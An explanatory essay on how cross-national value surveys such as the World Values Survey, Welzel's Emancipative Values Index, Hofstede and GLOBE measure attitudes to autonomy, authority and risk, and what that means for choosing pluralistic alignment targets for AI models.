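# Using cross-national value surveys to decide whose values AI models follow

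## What value surveys ask and what an alignment target is

In cross-national value surveys, researchers ask samples of people in many countries the same questions about family, religion, work, politics and morality, so that they can compare the answers between places and over time. The largest is the World Values Survey (WVS), which the political scientist Ronald Inglehart and his team started in 1981 and which has since run in more than 120 societies. Its founders wanted to know how values affect the social, political and economic development of countries. People in very different societies now take advice on many of these subjects from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. AI researchers use the survey data as a record of what those people value. They compare models' answers with it, train models on it, and cite it when they argue about whose values a model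 should follow.

How much of this the data can bear is easiest to judge by following a single question all the way through.

### One question, from the doorstep to the model

In diaNEOsis' *WVS 2025 Questionnaire* (2025), the Greek version of the World Values Survey's current core questionnaire, the interviewer hands the respondent a card listing eleven qualities that children might learn at home and asks the respondent to choose up to five that are especially important. The qualities are good manners, independence, hard work, a sense of responsibility, imagination, tolerance and respect for others, thrift, determination, religious faith, unselfishness and obedience. The interviewer must read the question exactly as worded and should not try to clarify it. Each quality gets a 1 if the respondent mentions it and a 0 if not.

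If 480 of a country's 1,200 respondents mention obedience (the numbers are invented), the country mean for this item, which is the average of its respondents' answers, is 0.40. Even a perfectly random sample of that size has a margin of error of nearly plus or minus 3 percentage points. The limit of five matters more, because a parent who would have named obedience sixth gets the same 0 as a parent who thinks obedience harms children. The 0.40 therefore measures how often respondents choose obedience over other qualities on the card, not how many are in favour of it.

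Respondents are also describing themselves to a stranger, which may make their answers less accurate. *World Values Survey* (2026), a summary of the latest Greek results by the Greek research organisation diaNEOsis, reports that 92% of respondents said they always or usually vote in both local and national elections. Official turnout in the national election of June 2023 was 53%. Inaccurate voter rolls could account for some of that gap, though diaNEOsis doubts that they account for all of it. Answers about obedience can't be checked this way because there is no official figure to compare them with.

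Suppose someone in the invented country asks a chatbot what to do about a nine-year-old who argues over every rule. The 0.40 does not determine how the chatbot should reply. A developer could conclude, consistently with the data, that the model should recommend obedience in 40% of its answers, always mention it as one respectable view, or leave it out because most people left it off their list.

Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) took this step explicitly in *PLURAL*, a dataset for training models on survey answers. They arranged the survey items into 59 groups of related questions, including one on child qualities, and sorted the groups by the kind of belief involved. They kept the 41 groups about what people ought to do and dropped the other 18, which were about how the world is or the respondent's own habits, because such beliefs "do not specify what AI should recommend in a value-laden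 dilemma". They then used a language model to turn each sampled person's answers into realistic requests to an assistant, each with one reply that fits the answers and one that conflicts with them.

The sorting is sensible, but the argument for it works only if the remaining 41 groups *do* specify what AI should recommend. A view on how to bring up children is a view about what people ought to do, but the interviewer never asked whether AI should recommend it to other families.

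### How the surveys work

National teams carry out the WVS under shared rules. They interview people aged 18 and over who have lived in a private household in the country for the past six months, whatever their citizenship or language. This excludes prisoners, care home residents and recent arrivals. The teams draw probability samples, in which each person has a known chance of selection. They usually sample in stages, from districts down to households. A scientific committee has to approve the design before fieldwork starts.

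Until 2012 the rules required at least 1,000 respondents per country. For 2017–2022 the requirement became an *effective* sample of 1,200, or 1,000 in countries with fewer than two million people. Effective size is reduced to account for clustering. Neighbours tend to resemble each other, so 1,200 people from a few dozen districts provide less information than 1,200 chosen at random across the country. The minimum is the same for Uruguay and India, which is fine for describing each country but awkward for pooling the data and treating the result as representative of humanity.

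The WVS writes its master questionnaire in English, and each team must translate it into every language that at least 15% of the country's people speak. In a country with many small languages, many people may still have to answer in their second language. Most interviews take place face to face, but in the 2017–2022 wave the American team used the web and the telephone, while the Australian and Japanese teams combined the web with post. People may admit things online that they would not tell an interviewer in person, so some of the difference between two countries can come from the survey method.

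The WVS grew out of the European Values Study (EVS). Since 2017 the two have divided the work, with the EVS surveying Europe and the WVS the rest of the world. Each organisation drafted its own questionnaire, and the questions they share form the common core of the joint EVS/WVS file.

Papers on AI do not always distinguish between two merged datasets. The European Values Study's *new dataset versions* describes a joint file for 2017–2022, with more than 156,000 respondents from 92 countries or regions, and separately the Integrated Values Surveys for 1981–2022, which combine 466 surveys from 118 countries and territories. Agarwal and colleagues call their source the Integrated Values Survey (IVS), but their figures, 156,658 people in 92 countries, match the joint file. When a paper cites "the IVS", the years covered can help readers tell which dataset it used.

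Since 1981, the World Values Survey (WVS) has covered countries with almost 90% of the world's population, according to the Center for Political Studies' *WVS World Values Survey*. But many of these countries took part only in some waves, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Afghanistan are not in the list for 1981–2022. In a call for new national teams, the World Values Survey (2025) mainly sought researchers to cover Central America, Sub-Saharan Africa, South-East Asia and the Middle East. Much of the problem is that each team must raise the money for its own fieldwork, a requirement stated in the same call. *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*, from the Policy Institute at King's, reports that the British team has a £1 million grant for its 2026 survey. Few universities in the regions where the WVS lacks teams could count on a similar grant.

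The eighth wave began in Canada and Thailand in January 2024 and is still under way, with a target of more than 80 countries. Greek fieldwork in March and April 2025 reached 1,200 people through home interviews and an online panel. The European Values Study's *Survey 2026* reports that the first country in the new EVS round started interviewing in December 2025 and others followed during 2026. Under the European Values Study's *EVS WVS cooperation agreement* (2023), the two organisations planned their joint European survey for 2026–2027. Until the new data arrive, almost all the answers in the latest merged file date from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

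The new wave includes one question about AI. IPSA's *New Topics for Inclusion into the World Values Survey-8 (2023-2026) Questionnaire* set out a plan to repeat about 60% of the old questionnaire and open the rest, some 100 to 120 items, to new topics. The only AI item in the Greek core questionnaire is whether artificial intelligence is good or bad for humanity. Interviewers can also record that a respondent has never heard of it, but they do not offer that option aloud. About one in three Greeks answered "bad", but this result gives no information about how an AI model should behave.

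### Other instruments

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory names ten basic values, including conformity, self-direction, security and power, and arranges them in a circle with conflicting values on opposite sides. The European Social Survey (ESS) measures these values indirectly. According to GESIS, a German social science institute, respondents hear 21 short portraits of imaginary people and rate on a six-point scale how much each one resembles them. Obedience is included here too, as part of conformity, through a portrait of someone who believes "that people should do what they're told".

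Some respondents see themselves in nearly every portrait. To correct for that, GESIS recommends subtracting a person's average across all 21 items from their score for each value. The result measures the person's priorities, such as how much conformity matters to them relative to the other values. The ESS has run every two years since 2002, on random samples with a target response rate of at least 70%. It requires a translation for any first language spoken by at least 5% of the population, a stricter rule than the WVS uses. But its reach is limited. The 2012 round had 54,673 respondents in 29 countries, all in or near Europe.

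Two other schemes come from the study of business. Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, derived his dimensions from questionnaires that IBM staff around the world filled in during the late 1960s and early 1970s. The best known are power distance (how far people accept that power is unequal), individualism and uncertainty avoidance. Michael Minkov later revised the model, and one version draws on data from the World Values Survey. GLOBE, a project on leadership across cultures, scores 62 societies on nine dimensions, using answers from about 17,300 middle managers. Managers are better paid and better educated than most of their compatriots and have spent years inside organisations, so an AI model that matches a country's GLOBE profile matches its managers, not necessarily its wider population. Agarwal and colleagues use GLOBE to test models trained on the general population's answers,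 which gives them an independent check but means the models are trained on one population and tested against another.

### The cultural map

Much of the AI literature draws on the World Values Survey (WVS) through one chart, the cultural map that Inglehart developed with the political scientist Christian Welzel. The map places each country on two axes, which have the working names Tradrat and Survself in the WVS.

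The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. A country is near the traditional end if its people tend to say that God is very important in their lives, that abortion is never justifiable, that they are very proud of their nationality and that more respect for authority would be a good thing. The axis also uses a fifth measure, an "autonomy index" based on the card with the child qualities. The index adds a point each for independence and determination and subtracts a point each for religious faith and obedience, so each respondent scores between −2 and +2.

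The horizontal axis runs from survival to self-expression values. People towards the survival end put order and stable prices ahead of free speech and a say in government, describe themselves as less happy, reject homosexuality, would not sign a petition and think you need to be very careful in dealing with others. All ten components of the two axes are still in the Greek questionnaire for the eighth wave.

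Inglehart and Welzel grouped these questions into two axes using factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying scales along which many answers vary together. The two scales are worth keeping separate because a country can score high on one and low on the other. Russia and other formerly communist countries tend to combine secular-rational values with survival values, while Mexico and much of Latin America tend to combine traditional values with self-expression values. Welzel later built a separate twelve-item score, the Emancipative Values Index, to measure how much people want control over their own lives and grant it equally to others.

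The map summarizes countries' values well, but it is risky to use as an alignment target. Each country is one dot, and the dot is an average of averages, so a society where everyone holds middling views can land in the same place as one split between two opposed camps. A country's position also depends on which other countries are in the analysis. The axes combine values that a developer may want to treat separately. For example, a "traditional" score does not show whether it comes from religious belief or national pride. Researchers have nonetheless placed language models on the map by having them answer the ten questions.

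### What an alignment target is

An alignment target is the set of values, preferences or rules that developers try to make an AI model follow. It need not be written down. In the standard training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of model answers and developers adjust the model towards the answers people prefer, so the target is the pooled preferences of the people who did the comparing. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, point out that this method assumes a model should fit the average preference, and so treats disagreement between people as noise.

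Developers often say that they want to align AI with "human values". On some questions, that phrase is specific enough. On a ten-point scale where 1 means "never justifiable", Greek respondents give theft an average of 1.7 and wife-beating 1.5, and a developer can act on those answers without a theory of how to aggregate them. The phrase is too vague for abortion, which averages 6.3. In the invented country above, the 480 people who chose obedience and the 720 who did not all expressed human values. Someone still has to decide which humans count, which of their views should affect how an AI behaves, and what to do when those views conflict.

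The values that AI models should aim at are plural and contested. The philosopher Iason Gabriel made this point in 2020, and *Whose Alignment?* (2026), which compares how models decide on behalf of different organisations, repeats it. *Towards Pluralistic Alignment of LLMs* (Shetty, Naseem and colleagues, 2026) quotes the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that modern democracies contain doctrines that are reasonable but incompatible. If Rawls is right, better data from a larger survey would describe the disagreement more precisely but would not settle it.

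### Three kinds of pluralistic model

Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to build models that serve people with different values, rather than assuming that everyone shares one set. Sorensen and colleagues define it in three ways, and the same survey data would lead to quite different model behaviour under each.

An Overton pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a query $x$. Its output $M(x)$ should equal $W(x)$, the set of those answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", a political science term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. The parent of the argumentative nine-year-old would get both the case for insisting on obedience and the case for letting the child argue.

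The result then depends on how "reasonable" is defined. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. Shetty and colleagues, restating the framework two years later, refer instead to answers that the majority would agree with. A view with 40% support is inside the window under the first definition and outside it under the second. Sorensen and colleagues suggest polling people and setting a minimum level of support, which would give surveys a direct role in deciding which answers are reasonable. They also recognize the risk of false balance, where a model presents a weak position as equal to a strong one.

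Steerable pluralism means that the model adopts a stated perspective on request. Given a query $x$ and an attribute $a$, such as a religion, a political philosophy or a nationality, the response $M(x, a)$ should faithfully reflect $a$. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) places most work on cultural alignment in this category, along with personalisation for single users. Faithfulness is harder to define when the attribute is a country. A society in which 40% choose obedience, for example, has no single view for the model to reflect. Sorensen and colleagues concede that people within a population may still disagree, and they warn that broad attributes can reduce people to stereotypes.

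A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a reference population $G$ would:

$$P_M(y \mid x) = P_G(y \mid x)$$

In Shetty and colleagues' example, if 80% of a population oppose a drastic cut in immigration and 20% support it, the model should answer "no" 80% of the time and "yes" 20% of the time. Researchers need this match when they try out a questionnaire on simulated respondents, and the two survey benchmarks that *Reflections and New Directions* singles out as widely used, OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, both test for it. Because the goal is to match proportions, Sorensen and colleagues prefer to compare whole distributions of answers, where others compare averages. Matching a population has two drawbacks. The model expresses harmful opinions as often as they occur in the population, and the developer has to choose which population to match. Sorensen and colleagues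 ask which one that would be for a general-purpose model such as ChatGPT and leave the question open.

Survey data come as percentages of a defined population, which is the form distributional pluralism needs. But a person who asks for advice wants a considered answer, not one picked at random, as when a model advises four in ten parents to teach their children obedience simply to match a survey. Overton and steerable pluralism suit advice better, and for both of them the percentages are only a starting point.

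A designer who wants to use the answers about obedience must make several decisions, and the early ones limit the later ones. The designer must decide whose answers to use (one country's adults, the model's actual users, everyone) and whether a question about children bears on what a model should say at all. If the answers come from several countries, they have to mean the same thing in each, a requirement called measurement invariance. The designer must then decide whether to keep the full spread of answers or reduce it to a mean, and choose an aggregation rule, the procedure that turns many people's answers into one target. The designer also has to decide how far the result may override other considerations, such as individual rights or medical evidence, which of the three kinds of pluralism the model should have, and how to tell afterwards whether training has worked. A designer who skips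 a decision still makes it by default. Someone who averages the country means and trains on the result has decided, perhaps without noticing, to give no weight to a quality the respondent would have ranked sixth and to give Uruguay as much weight as India.

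## Reading the survey evidence on autonomy and authority

Researchers use about a dozen topics in the World Values Survey as evidence about autonomy and authority. Three of them, obedience, independence and imagination, come from a card listing qualities in children. Interviewers also ask whether homosexuality, abortion and divorce can be justified, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always), and whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing, a bad thing or something the respondent wouldn't mind. Respondents also say how good or bad it would be for their country to have the army rule, or to have a strong leader who does not have to bother with parliament and elections.

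The percentages below come from King's College London's *Parenting priorities* (2023) and *Democracy in theory and practice* (2023), which compare 24 countries surveyed between 2017 and 2022. The first three columns show the percentage of people who chose each quality for children. The next two show the percentage who called each form of government very or fairly good, and the last shows the percentage who rated "people obey their rulers" at 8 or more out of 10 as an essential characteristic of democracy.

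| Country | Independence | Imagination | Obedience | Strong leader | Army rule | Obeying rulers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 60 | 40 | 3 | 27 | 2 | 3 |
| South Korea | 60 | 52 | 5 | 67 | 17 | 8 |
| China | 79 | 22 | 6 | 41 | 41 | 42 |
| Sweden | 66 | 44 | 7 | 19 | 6 | 26 |
| United Kingdom | 53 | 37 | 12 | 24 | 11 | 22 |
| United States | 56 | 30 | 21 | 38 | 21 | 26 |
| Indonesia | 54 | 7 | 32 | 59 | 64 | 69 |
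| Philippines | 54 | 10 | 33 | 75 | 63 | 40 |
| Spain | 47 | 36 | 41 | 23 | 10 | 38 |
| Egypt | 14 | 6 | 56 | 28 | – | 31 |
| Mexico | 33 | 20 | 57 | 70 | 44 | 23 |
| Nigeria | 31 | 14 | 58 | 60 | 40 | 64 |

### Authority at home and authority in government

Valuing obedience in children and approving of a strong leader who can ignore parliament and elections are separate attitudes. Across all 24 countries, the correlation between the two percentages is only about 0.4. In South Korea, hardly anyone picks obedience for children, yet 67% approve of a strong leader. Egypt has the opposite combination. The two can also move in opposite directions within a country. The share of Americans choosing obedience fell from 39% in 1990 to 21% in 2017, while approval of a strong leader rose from 24% in 1995 to 38% in 2017. A developer who concluded from the Korean 67% that Korean parents want a chatbot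 to recommend strict discipline would be wrong, since the obedience answers suggest the opposite.

Approval of a strong leader is hard to interpret even as a political view. In the Philippines, 74% call democracy a good way to govern and 75% say the same of a strong leader, so at least 49% must have said both. The wording of the question probably affects the answers too. Pew Research Center (2024) asked about a leader who makes decisions without interference from parliament or the courts. Majorities rejected the idea in all but five of 24 countries, and a median of 26% favoured it. Democracy Digest's *Rift in democratic attitudes opening up across the world* quotes an analysis by The Economist that found more than two-fifths favoured strongmen in the latest WVS wave. The two surveys cover different countries, so wording can't explain the whole gap. The Wire's *India Leads in Support for Autocracy,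 Military Rule Among Surveyed Nations* reports that India had the highest figure in Pew's survey, at 67%, up from 55% in 2017.

The answers also depend on who is in office. Good Authority's *More Republicans now support "strong leaders" who "bend the rules"* (2026) presents figures from the AmericasBarometer, a separate survey. Republican support for a strong leader who bends the rules rose by about 34 points to 58% between 2023, under President Biden, and 2025, under President Trump. Much of that support may be approval of a particular president. A value that changes that much in two years is a poor choice for training a model.

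The item on respect for authority has a different problem, which is that respondents judge a change. In the WVS data for the United States from 2017, 55% of respondents said greater respect for authority would be a good thing and 12% a bad thing. In the data for Ukraine from 2020, only 27% said good, 43% didn't mind and 18% didn't know. (These percentages are unweighted, so they don't correct for unevenness in the sample.) Someone who thinks people already respect authority enough may well answer "don't mind", and so may someone with no view. The question also doesn't specify whose authority it means, so a respondent could be thinking of teachers, the police or the president.

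### How the Emancipative Values Index works

In *Freedom Rising* (2013), Welzel combined some of these questions with others to make the Emancipative Values Index (EVI). He looked for items that emphasise freedom of choice, equality of opportunity or both, and that the WVS had repeated over the years. He settled on twelve, in four groups of three.

| Group | Items | Score for each item |
|---|---|---|
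| Autonomy | Independence, imagination and obedience as qualities for children | 1 for naming independence, 1 for naming imagination, 1 for *not* naming obedience |
| Equality | Men have more right to scarce jobs; university matters more for a boy; men make better political leaders | From 0 for agreeing to 1 for disagreeing, with steps between |
| Choice | Whether homosexuality, abortion and divorce are justifiable | The answer minus 1, divided by 9 |
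| Voice | Free speech, more say in government, and more say at work and in the community, as aims for the country | 1 if first priority, 0.5 if second, otherwise 0 |

Each group score is the average of its three items, and the index is the average of the four groups:

$$\text{EVI} = \frac{\text{autonomy} + \text{equality} + \text{choice} + \text{voice}}{4}$$

A hypothetical respondent names independence but neither imagination nor obedience, so she scores 0.67 on autonomy. She rejects giving men first claim on jobs (1), disagrees that university matters more for boys (0.75) and agrees that men make better leaders (0.25), which also averages 0.67. She rates homosexuality 4, abortion 3 and divorce 7, for a choice score of 0.41. Free speech and a say at work are each her second priority on their cards, so her voice score is 0.33. Her EVI is 0.52.

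Several details of the scoring matter when using the index as a target. Respondents score as much for leaving obedience off the list as for naming independence. Free speech and a say in government are on the same card, and only one can be ranked first, so nobody can score above 0.83 on voice. For the equality items, Welzel scores "agree" as 0.25 in his description but 0.33 in his published code. The difference changes an overall score by less than 0.02, but anyone reproducing the index should still state which value they used. The index doesn't include the questions on strong leaders and army rule. Respect for authority is part of Welzel's separate index of secular values, along with national pride and wanting to make one's parents proud.

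Countries can also reach similar scores with different answers. Applying the autonomy formula to the percentages in the first table gives China 0.65, the United Kingdom 0.59 and the United States 0.55. Chinese respondents rarely choose imagination, but China scores highest because so many choose independence and so few choose obedience. Using WVS data up to 2008, Alexander, Inglehart and Welzel (2015), in *Emancipating Sexuality*, report averages of 0.56 for equality, 0.44 for autonomy, 0.36 for voice and 0.31 for choice. They also found that choice correlates with the other three at 0.59 to 0.73 between countries but only 0.23 to 0.33 between individuals, so a person's view of divorce does little to predict how much that person values free speech. The index may therefore describe a society reasonably well but predict an individual user's values poorly. Comparisons between societies are also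 disputed. Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, found that the index fails the standard test of comparability between countries and that only the choice items pass a less strict one.

### Schwartz and Hofstede on the same ground

Besides his ten personal values, Schwartz has a theory of how cultures differ, which includes a dimension running from embeddedness to autonomy. In an embedded culture, people find meaning mainly as members of a group, and social order, tradition and obedience rank high. In an autonomous culture, people find meaning in their own ideas (intellectual autonomy) or pleasures (affective autonomy). Schwartz based his country scores largely on surveys of teachers and students, who rated how important each value on a list was as a guiding principle in their lives.

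Hofstede calculated his power distance index from three questions to IBM staff: how often employees are afraid to disagree with their managers, which decision-making style their own boss has, and which style they would prefer. Only the last question is about what people want. The other answers describe the workplace, so a country can score high because its managers are overbearing, even if its employees resent it.

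All three schemes put the Nordic countries near the autonomous, low-deference end and many poorer countries towards the other. They disagree about France. Its power distance score is 68, nearly double the 35 of Germany and of Britain, but Schwartz ranks it among the most autonomous cultures, and only 23% of the French approve of a strong leader. People can work in steep hierarchies and still think for themselves. Gender equality makes up a quarter of the EVI but is not part of power distance, and Schwartz measures equality on a separate dimension that runs from hierarchy to egalitarianism. Hofstede's questions are the most relevant to an assistant that drafts emails to the boss, but the answers he collected are half a century old and come from one company. The EVI is more relevant to a model answering questions about family and sex.

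### Forty years of drifting apart

Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, asked whether countries' values have become more or less alike since the WVS began. They analysed 406,185 people from the 76 countries with at least two waves of data, using 40 value items that appeared in all seven waves. They rescaled every item to run from 0 to 1 and took each country's mean in each wave. For each item and wave, they calculated the standard deviation of the country means. If it grows from wave to wave, countries are diverging on that item.

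Countries diverged on 27 of the 40 items. They diverged most on seven of them, which were whether homosexuality, euthanasia, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion can be justified, and obedience in children. Between the first wave and the last, the spread grew by 141% for homosexuality, 94% for prostitution, 61% for euthanasia and 42% for child obedience. Countries tended to diverge faster on items that track the EVI more closely (a correlation of 0.54). Jackson and Medvedev found no significant link of this kind with Welzel's secular values.

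Australia and Pakistan illustrate the pattern. Between each country's first and most recent World Values Survey, the share of people who chose obedience as a quality to encourage in children fell from 39% to 18% in Australia but rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan. Acceptance of divorce, on a scale from 0 (never justifiable) to 1 (always justifiable), rose in both countries, but much more in Australia (from 0.45 to 0.74) than in Pakistan (from 0.10 to 0.15).

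The share of Australians choosing obedience probably fell less smoothly than the two endpoints suggest. King's College London reports that it was still 39% in 2005, when the card listed ten qualities instead of the current eleven. The shorter list may have raised that year's figure, because respondents had fewer alternatives to obedience for their five choices.

The 141% figure compares very different sets of countries because the first wave was so small. One part of the analysis has 11 countries at the start and 52 at the end. Jackson and Medvedev addressed this problem by following the same 33 countries through the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. They used a second measure, distinctiveness, which is a country's average distance from the global median across all 40 items. It rose by about 0.01 on the 0-to-1 scale from the 1990s to the 2000s. The direction of change is therefore fairly certain, but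 the average change is small, and most of the large changes were on a few questions about sex, death and family.

The divergence also seems to have slowed. The spread on the top seven items grew clearly up to the fifth wave, in the second half of the 2000s, and then flattened. Among the fixed set of 33 countries, there was no significant change between the 2000s and the 2010s. Jackson and Medvedev's models support a gradual slowdown more than a sudden stop. Either way, the early trend is a poor basis for forecasting how far apart users will be in 2035.

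### Security, wealth and their rivals

Inglehart's explanation, which he began to develop in the 1970s, is that people who grow up without fear of hunger or violence take survival for granted, and so give more weight to self-expression and personal autonomy. This is a form of modernization theory, which holds that economic development changes culture in a broadly predictable direction.

Alexander and colleagues give a later version, which Welzel calls the utility ladder of freedoms. It holds that a legal right to choose is of little use to someone with few options. As people live longer, have fewer children, study for longer and earn more, they gain options, freedoms become useful to them, and they start to value those freedoms. The theory also predicts that options shared by most of a society matter more than one person's private advantages, because people grant freedoms more readily when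 others do the same for them. Support for sexual freedom should grow only where religion loses influence, and the young should change most, because values become more fixed with age.

Some of the evidence fits well. Alexander and colleagues compared the first and latest surveys of fifty societies, on average 17 years apart. Acceptance of homosexuality, abortion and divorce rose by 0.10 on a 0-to-1 scale, with clear rises in 37 societies and clear falls in 5. Park and Lau analyzed answers from 227,431 parents in 90 nations and found that independence in children was more popular in wealthier and better-educated countries.

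The claim about age fits less well, at least in Britain. According to King's College London, the share choosing obedience fell over roughly two decades from 1999, from 56% to 24% among people born before 1945 and from 46% to 13% among baby boomers. Deaths among the oldest could explain a little of the decline, but most of it has to come from adults changing their minds, which we wouldn't predict from formative experience alone.

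Divergence doesn't refute the theory either, because countries moving in the same direction at different speeds will drift apart for a while. In the rival accounts, there is no single path. The sociologist Shmuel Eisenstadt argued that societies modernise in their own ways, without becoming Western. The political scientist Samuel Huntington expected cultural divisions to harden after the Cold War along lines of religion and historical civilisation.

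Jackson and Medvedev found that wealth was the strongest correlate of how similar countries' values were over the whole period, but the importance of geographical closeness more than doubled. Among countries with similar wealth, those with similar religions had more similar values. Richer countries had more distinctive values in Europe, but there was no significant link between wealth and distinctiveness in Asia or Africa. These regional comparisons use fewer countries.

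Jackson and Medvedev's best example is Hong Kong and Canada. Income per head in both rose from about $25,000 in 2000 to about $50,000 in 2020. Acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap grew by half. Jackson and Medvedev conclude that wealth affects values differently in different regions. But each figure also rose by about half of its starting value, which is close to what a modernization theorist would hope to see, so this pair alone isn't enough to choose between the two interpretations.

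A designer who discounted Pakistani answers on divorce as an early stage that Pakistan will leave behind, and aimed the model at where opinion is supposedly heading, would be relying on the most contested part of modernization theory. Pakistani answers on obedience have so far moved in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicts.

### Freedom for oneself and for other people

Countries still agree on a good deal. In all 24 countries that King's College London compared, a majority calls democracy a good way to govern, from 67% in Russia to 98% in Greece. Pew Research Center's *Attitudes toward different types of government systems* (2024) also reports majorities for representative democracy in every country polled. Some of this agreement is only about the word "democracy", since 69% of Indonesians but only 3% of Japanese think obeying rulers is essential to it. Agreement on good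 manners is easier to take at face value, with more than half of respondents in all 24 countries choosing them as important for children.

People prize autonomy more widely than the figures on obedience and divorce might suggest. In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) used three datasets, including the WVS, the largest of which covered 84,887 people in 62 countries. Values concerning autonomy, relatedness and competence ranked high nearly everywhere, and people largely agreed about them. Only conformity appeared to be a value that people within a culture share and that distinguishes their culture from others.

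This can be reconciled with the divergence on emancipative values, because the two sets of questions are about different people's freedom. Schwartz's respondents rate what matters in their own lives, while none of the EVI's twelve items is directly about whether respondents want to run their own lives. The autonomy items are about children, the equality items compare men with women, and in the choice items people judge acts that many of them will never commit themselves. The voice items come closest, but they are about aims for the country. Someone can care a great deal about making their own decisions and still think a daughter should not divorce. The most likely reading is that people nearly everywhere want autonomy for themselves but disagree about how much to grant others. Confirming this would require asking the same people both kinds of question about the same decisions.

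If this reading is right, a model needs different defaults for different requests. When a woman in Lahore asks for help choosing between two jobs, the model can safely start by treating the decision as hers, as it could in Melbourne. When her father asks how to stop her from taking one of them, he is claiming authority over someone else, and the surveys give reason to expect that people in the two cities would disagree about what a good answer is.

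## Reading the survey evidence on risk

People also ask AI models about decisions that could go badly for them, such as putting their savings into one company or hiking alone in winter. A model can warn them, refuse, or help without comment. A developer who wants to adapt this behaviour to different countries will find plenty of surveys on "attitudes to risk", but they measure at least five different things: how willing people are to take risks, how uncomfortable uncertainty makes them, how much they value security, whether they would choose security over freedom, and how dangerous they think their surroundings are. A country can score high on one of these and low on another.

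### Willingness to take risks

The Global Preferences Survey has the best data on willingness to take risks. It reached 80,000 people in 76 countries through Gallup's 2012 World Poll (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018, *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*). About half of the risk score comes from respondents rating, from 0 to 10, how willing they are in general to take risks. The rest comes from five hypothetical choices between a sure payment and a lottery.

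In the euro version, the draw gives an equal chance of €300 or nothing, and the first sure payment is €160. Respondents who take the sure payment are offered a lower one next, and those who prefer the draw are offered a higher one. Suppose a respondent takes the €160, prefers the draw to €80, takes €120, and then prefers the draw to €100 and to €110. The draw is worth between €110 and €120 to her. Its average payout is €150, so she would give up at least €30 to avoid the risk.

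Falk and colleagues chose these questions because they best predicted how 409 German students behaved in experiments with real money. For other countries, they scaled the amounts to the median household income. They also replaced "lottery" with "draw" after the word troubled some Muslim participants in a pilot, who might otherwise have seemed cautious when they were only avoiding gambling. They report in their appendix that the amounts shown to all 2,507 Iranian respondents were ten times too large, an error they could not correct afterwards. The measure still seems to reflect behavior outside Germany, since people with higher scores were more likely to smoke and to be self-employed in almost all countries.

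The ten most risk-tolerant countries were all in Africa or the Middle East. Sub-Saharan Africa averaged 0.34 standard deviations above the world mean, and the United States, Canada and Australia together averaged 0.15 above it. Western Europe averaged 0.11 below it. But differences between countries accounted for only 9.0% of the variation in people's scores. Random error in the answers makes that figure too low, because it inflates the differences between individuals. If error makes up 40% of the variation, which is roughly what earlier repeat tests of such questions suggest, the corrected share is 15%.

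Country averages can also mislead about individuals. *The Cultural Geography of Choice*, a summary of newer research on risk and patience, reports that people with higher incomes are more willing to take risks, yet average willingness is often lower in more developed countries. A developer who made a model more cautious with rich users because rich countries are often more cautious would be adjusting it in the wrong direction.

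### Discomfort with uncertainty

*Measuring Cultural Dimensions* (Gerlach and Eriksson, 2021) describes Hofstede's uncertainty avoidance as the degree to which members of a society feel uncomfortable with uncertain and ambiguous situations. Hofstede distinguished this from avoiding risk. For example, someone who can't bear waiting to hear about redundancies may resign first, which is riskier but ends the uncertainty.

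Hofstede's uncertainty avoidance index combines IBM employees' answers to three questions: whether an employee should ever break company rules, how long they expected to stay with the company, and how often they felt nervous or tense at work. The wiki chapter *Motivation and emotion/Book/2022/Uncertainty avoidance* (2022) lists scores of 112 for Greece and 104 for Portugal, against 23 for Denmark and 13 for Jamaica. Hofstede published scores only for countries, so they don't show how much people within a country differ.

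GLOBE, the study of managers, borrowed the name but asked different questions, none of them about nerves or job security. One item is about whether society spells out its requirements and instructions in detail so that citizens know what to do. Managers first rated how far this was true of their society ("practices" in GLOBE's terms) and later how far it should be true ("values").

In *What did GLOBE really measure?*, Hofstede (2006) compares his uncertainty avoidance index with GLOBE's values and practices scores. Across countries, his index correlates at only 0.35 with GLOBE's values scores and at −0.62 with its practices scores, so countries that score high on his index tend to score low on GLOBE's practices. GLOBE's two scores also correlate at −0.62 with each other, so managers who described their society as short of clear rules tended to want more of them.

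Hofstede attributes that gap to few people knowing other societies well enough to describe their own neutrally, so they describe it by criticising it. Maseland and van Hoorn (2009), in *Explaining the negative correlation between values and practices*, offer the simpler explanation that people ask for more of whatever they are short of. In their example, citizens whose government destroys bread will say that leaders should increase the supply, but once they have far too much bread, they will say the opposite, even though their values haven't changed.

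This fits seven of GLOBE's nine dimensions, where practices and values correlate negatively. It doesn't fit gender equality, where the correlation is positive (0.32). Maseland and van Hoorn accept that surveys probably measure a mixture of lasting values and current shortages. Even a mixture is a serious problem for anyone setting an alignment target. If Greek managers want clearer rules because Greek institutions provide too few, that doesn't mean Greeks want stricter rules from a chatbot.

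Researchers have already reached contradictory results by choosing different indexes of uncertainty avoidance. The University of Queensland describes two studies of corruption. The first used Hofstede's scores and found that the most corrupt countries had the highest uncertainty avoidance, while the second used GLOBE's and found the opposite. Alipour (2019), in *The conceptual difference really matters*, found that companies in 44 countries took fewer risks where Hofstede's index was high, but not where GLOBE's practices score was high.

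### Has anyone replicated Hofstede's dimension?

Michael Minkov has repeatedly tested Hofstede's uncertainty avoidance index, with conflicting results. His first test, done jointly with Hofstede, was a success. In *A replication of Hofstede's uncertainty avoidance dimension across nationally representative samples*, they built a new version from 2010 European Social Survey data on 25 European countries and Israel. It correlated at 0.81 with the original, though over only 17 countries.

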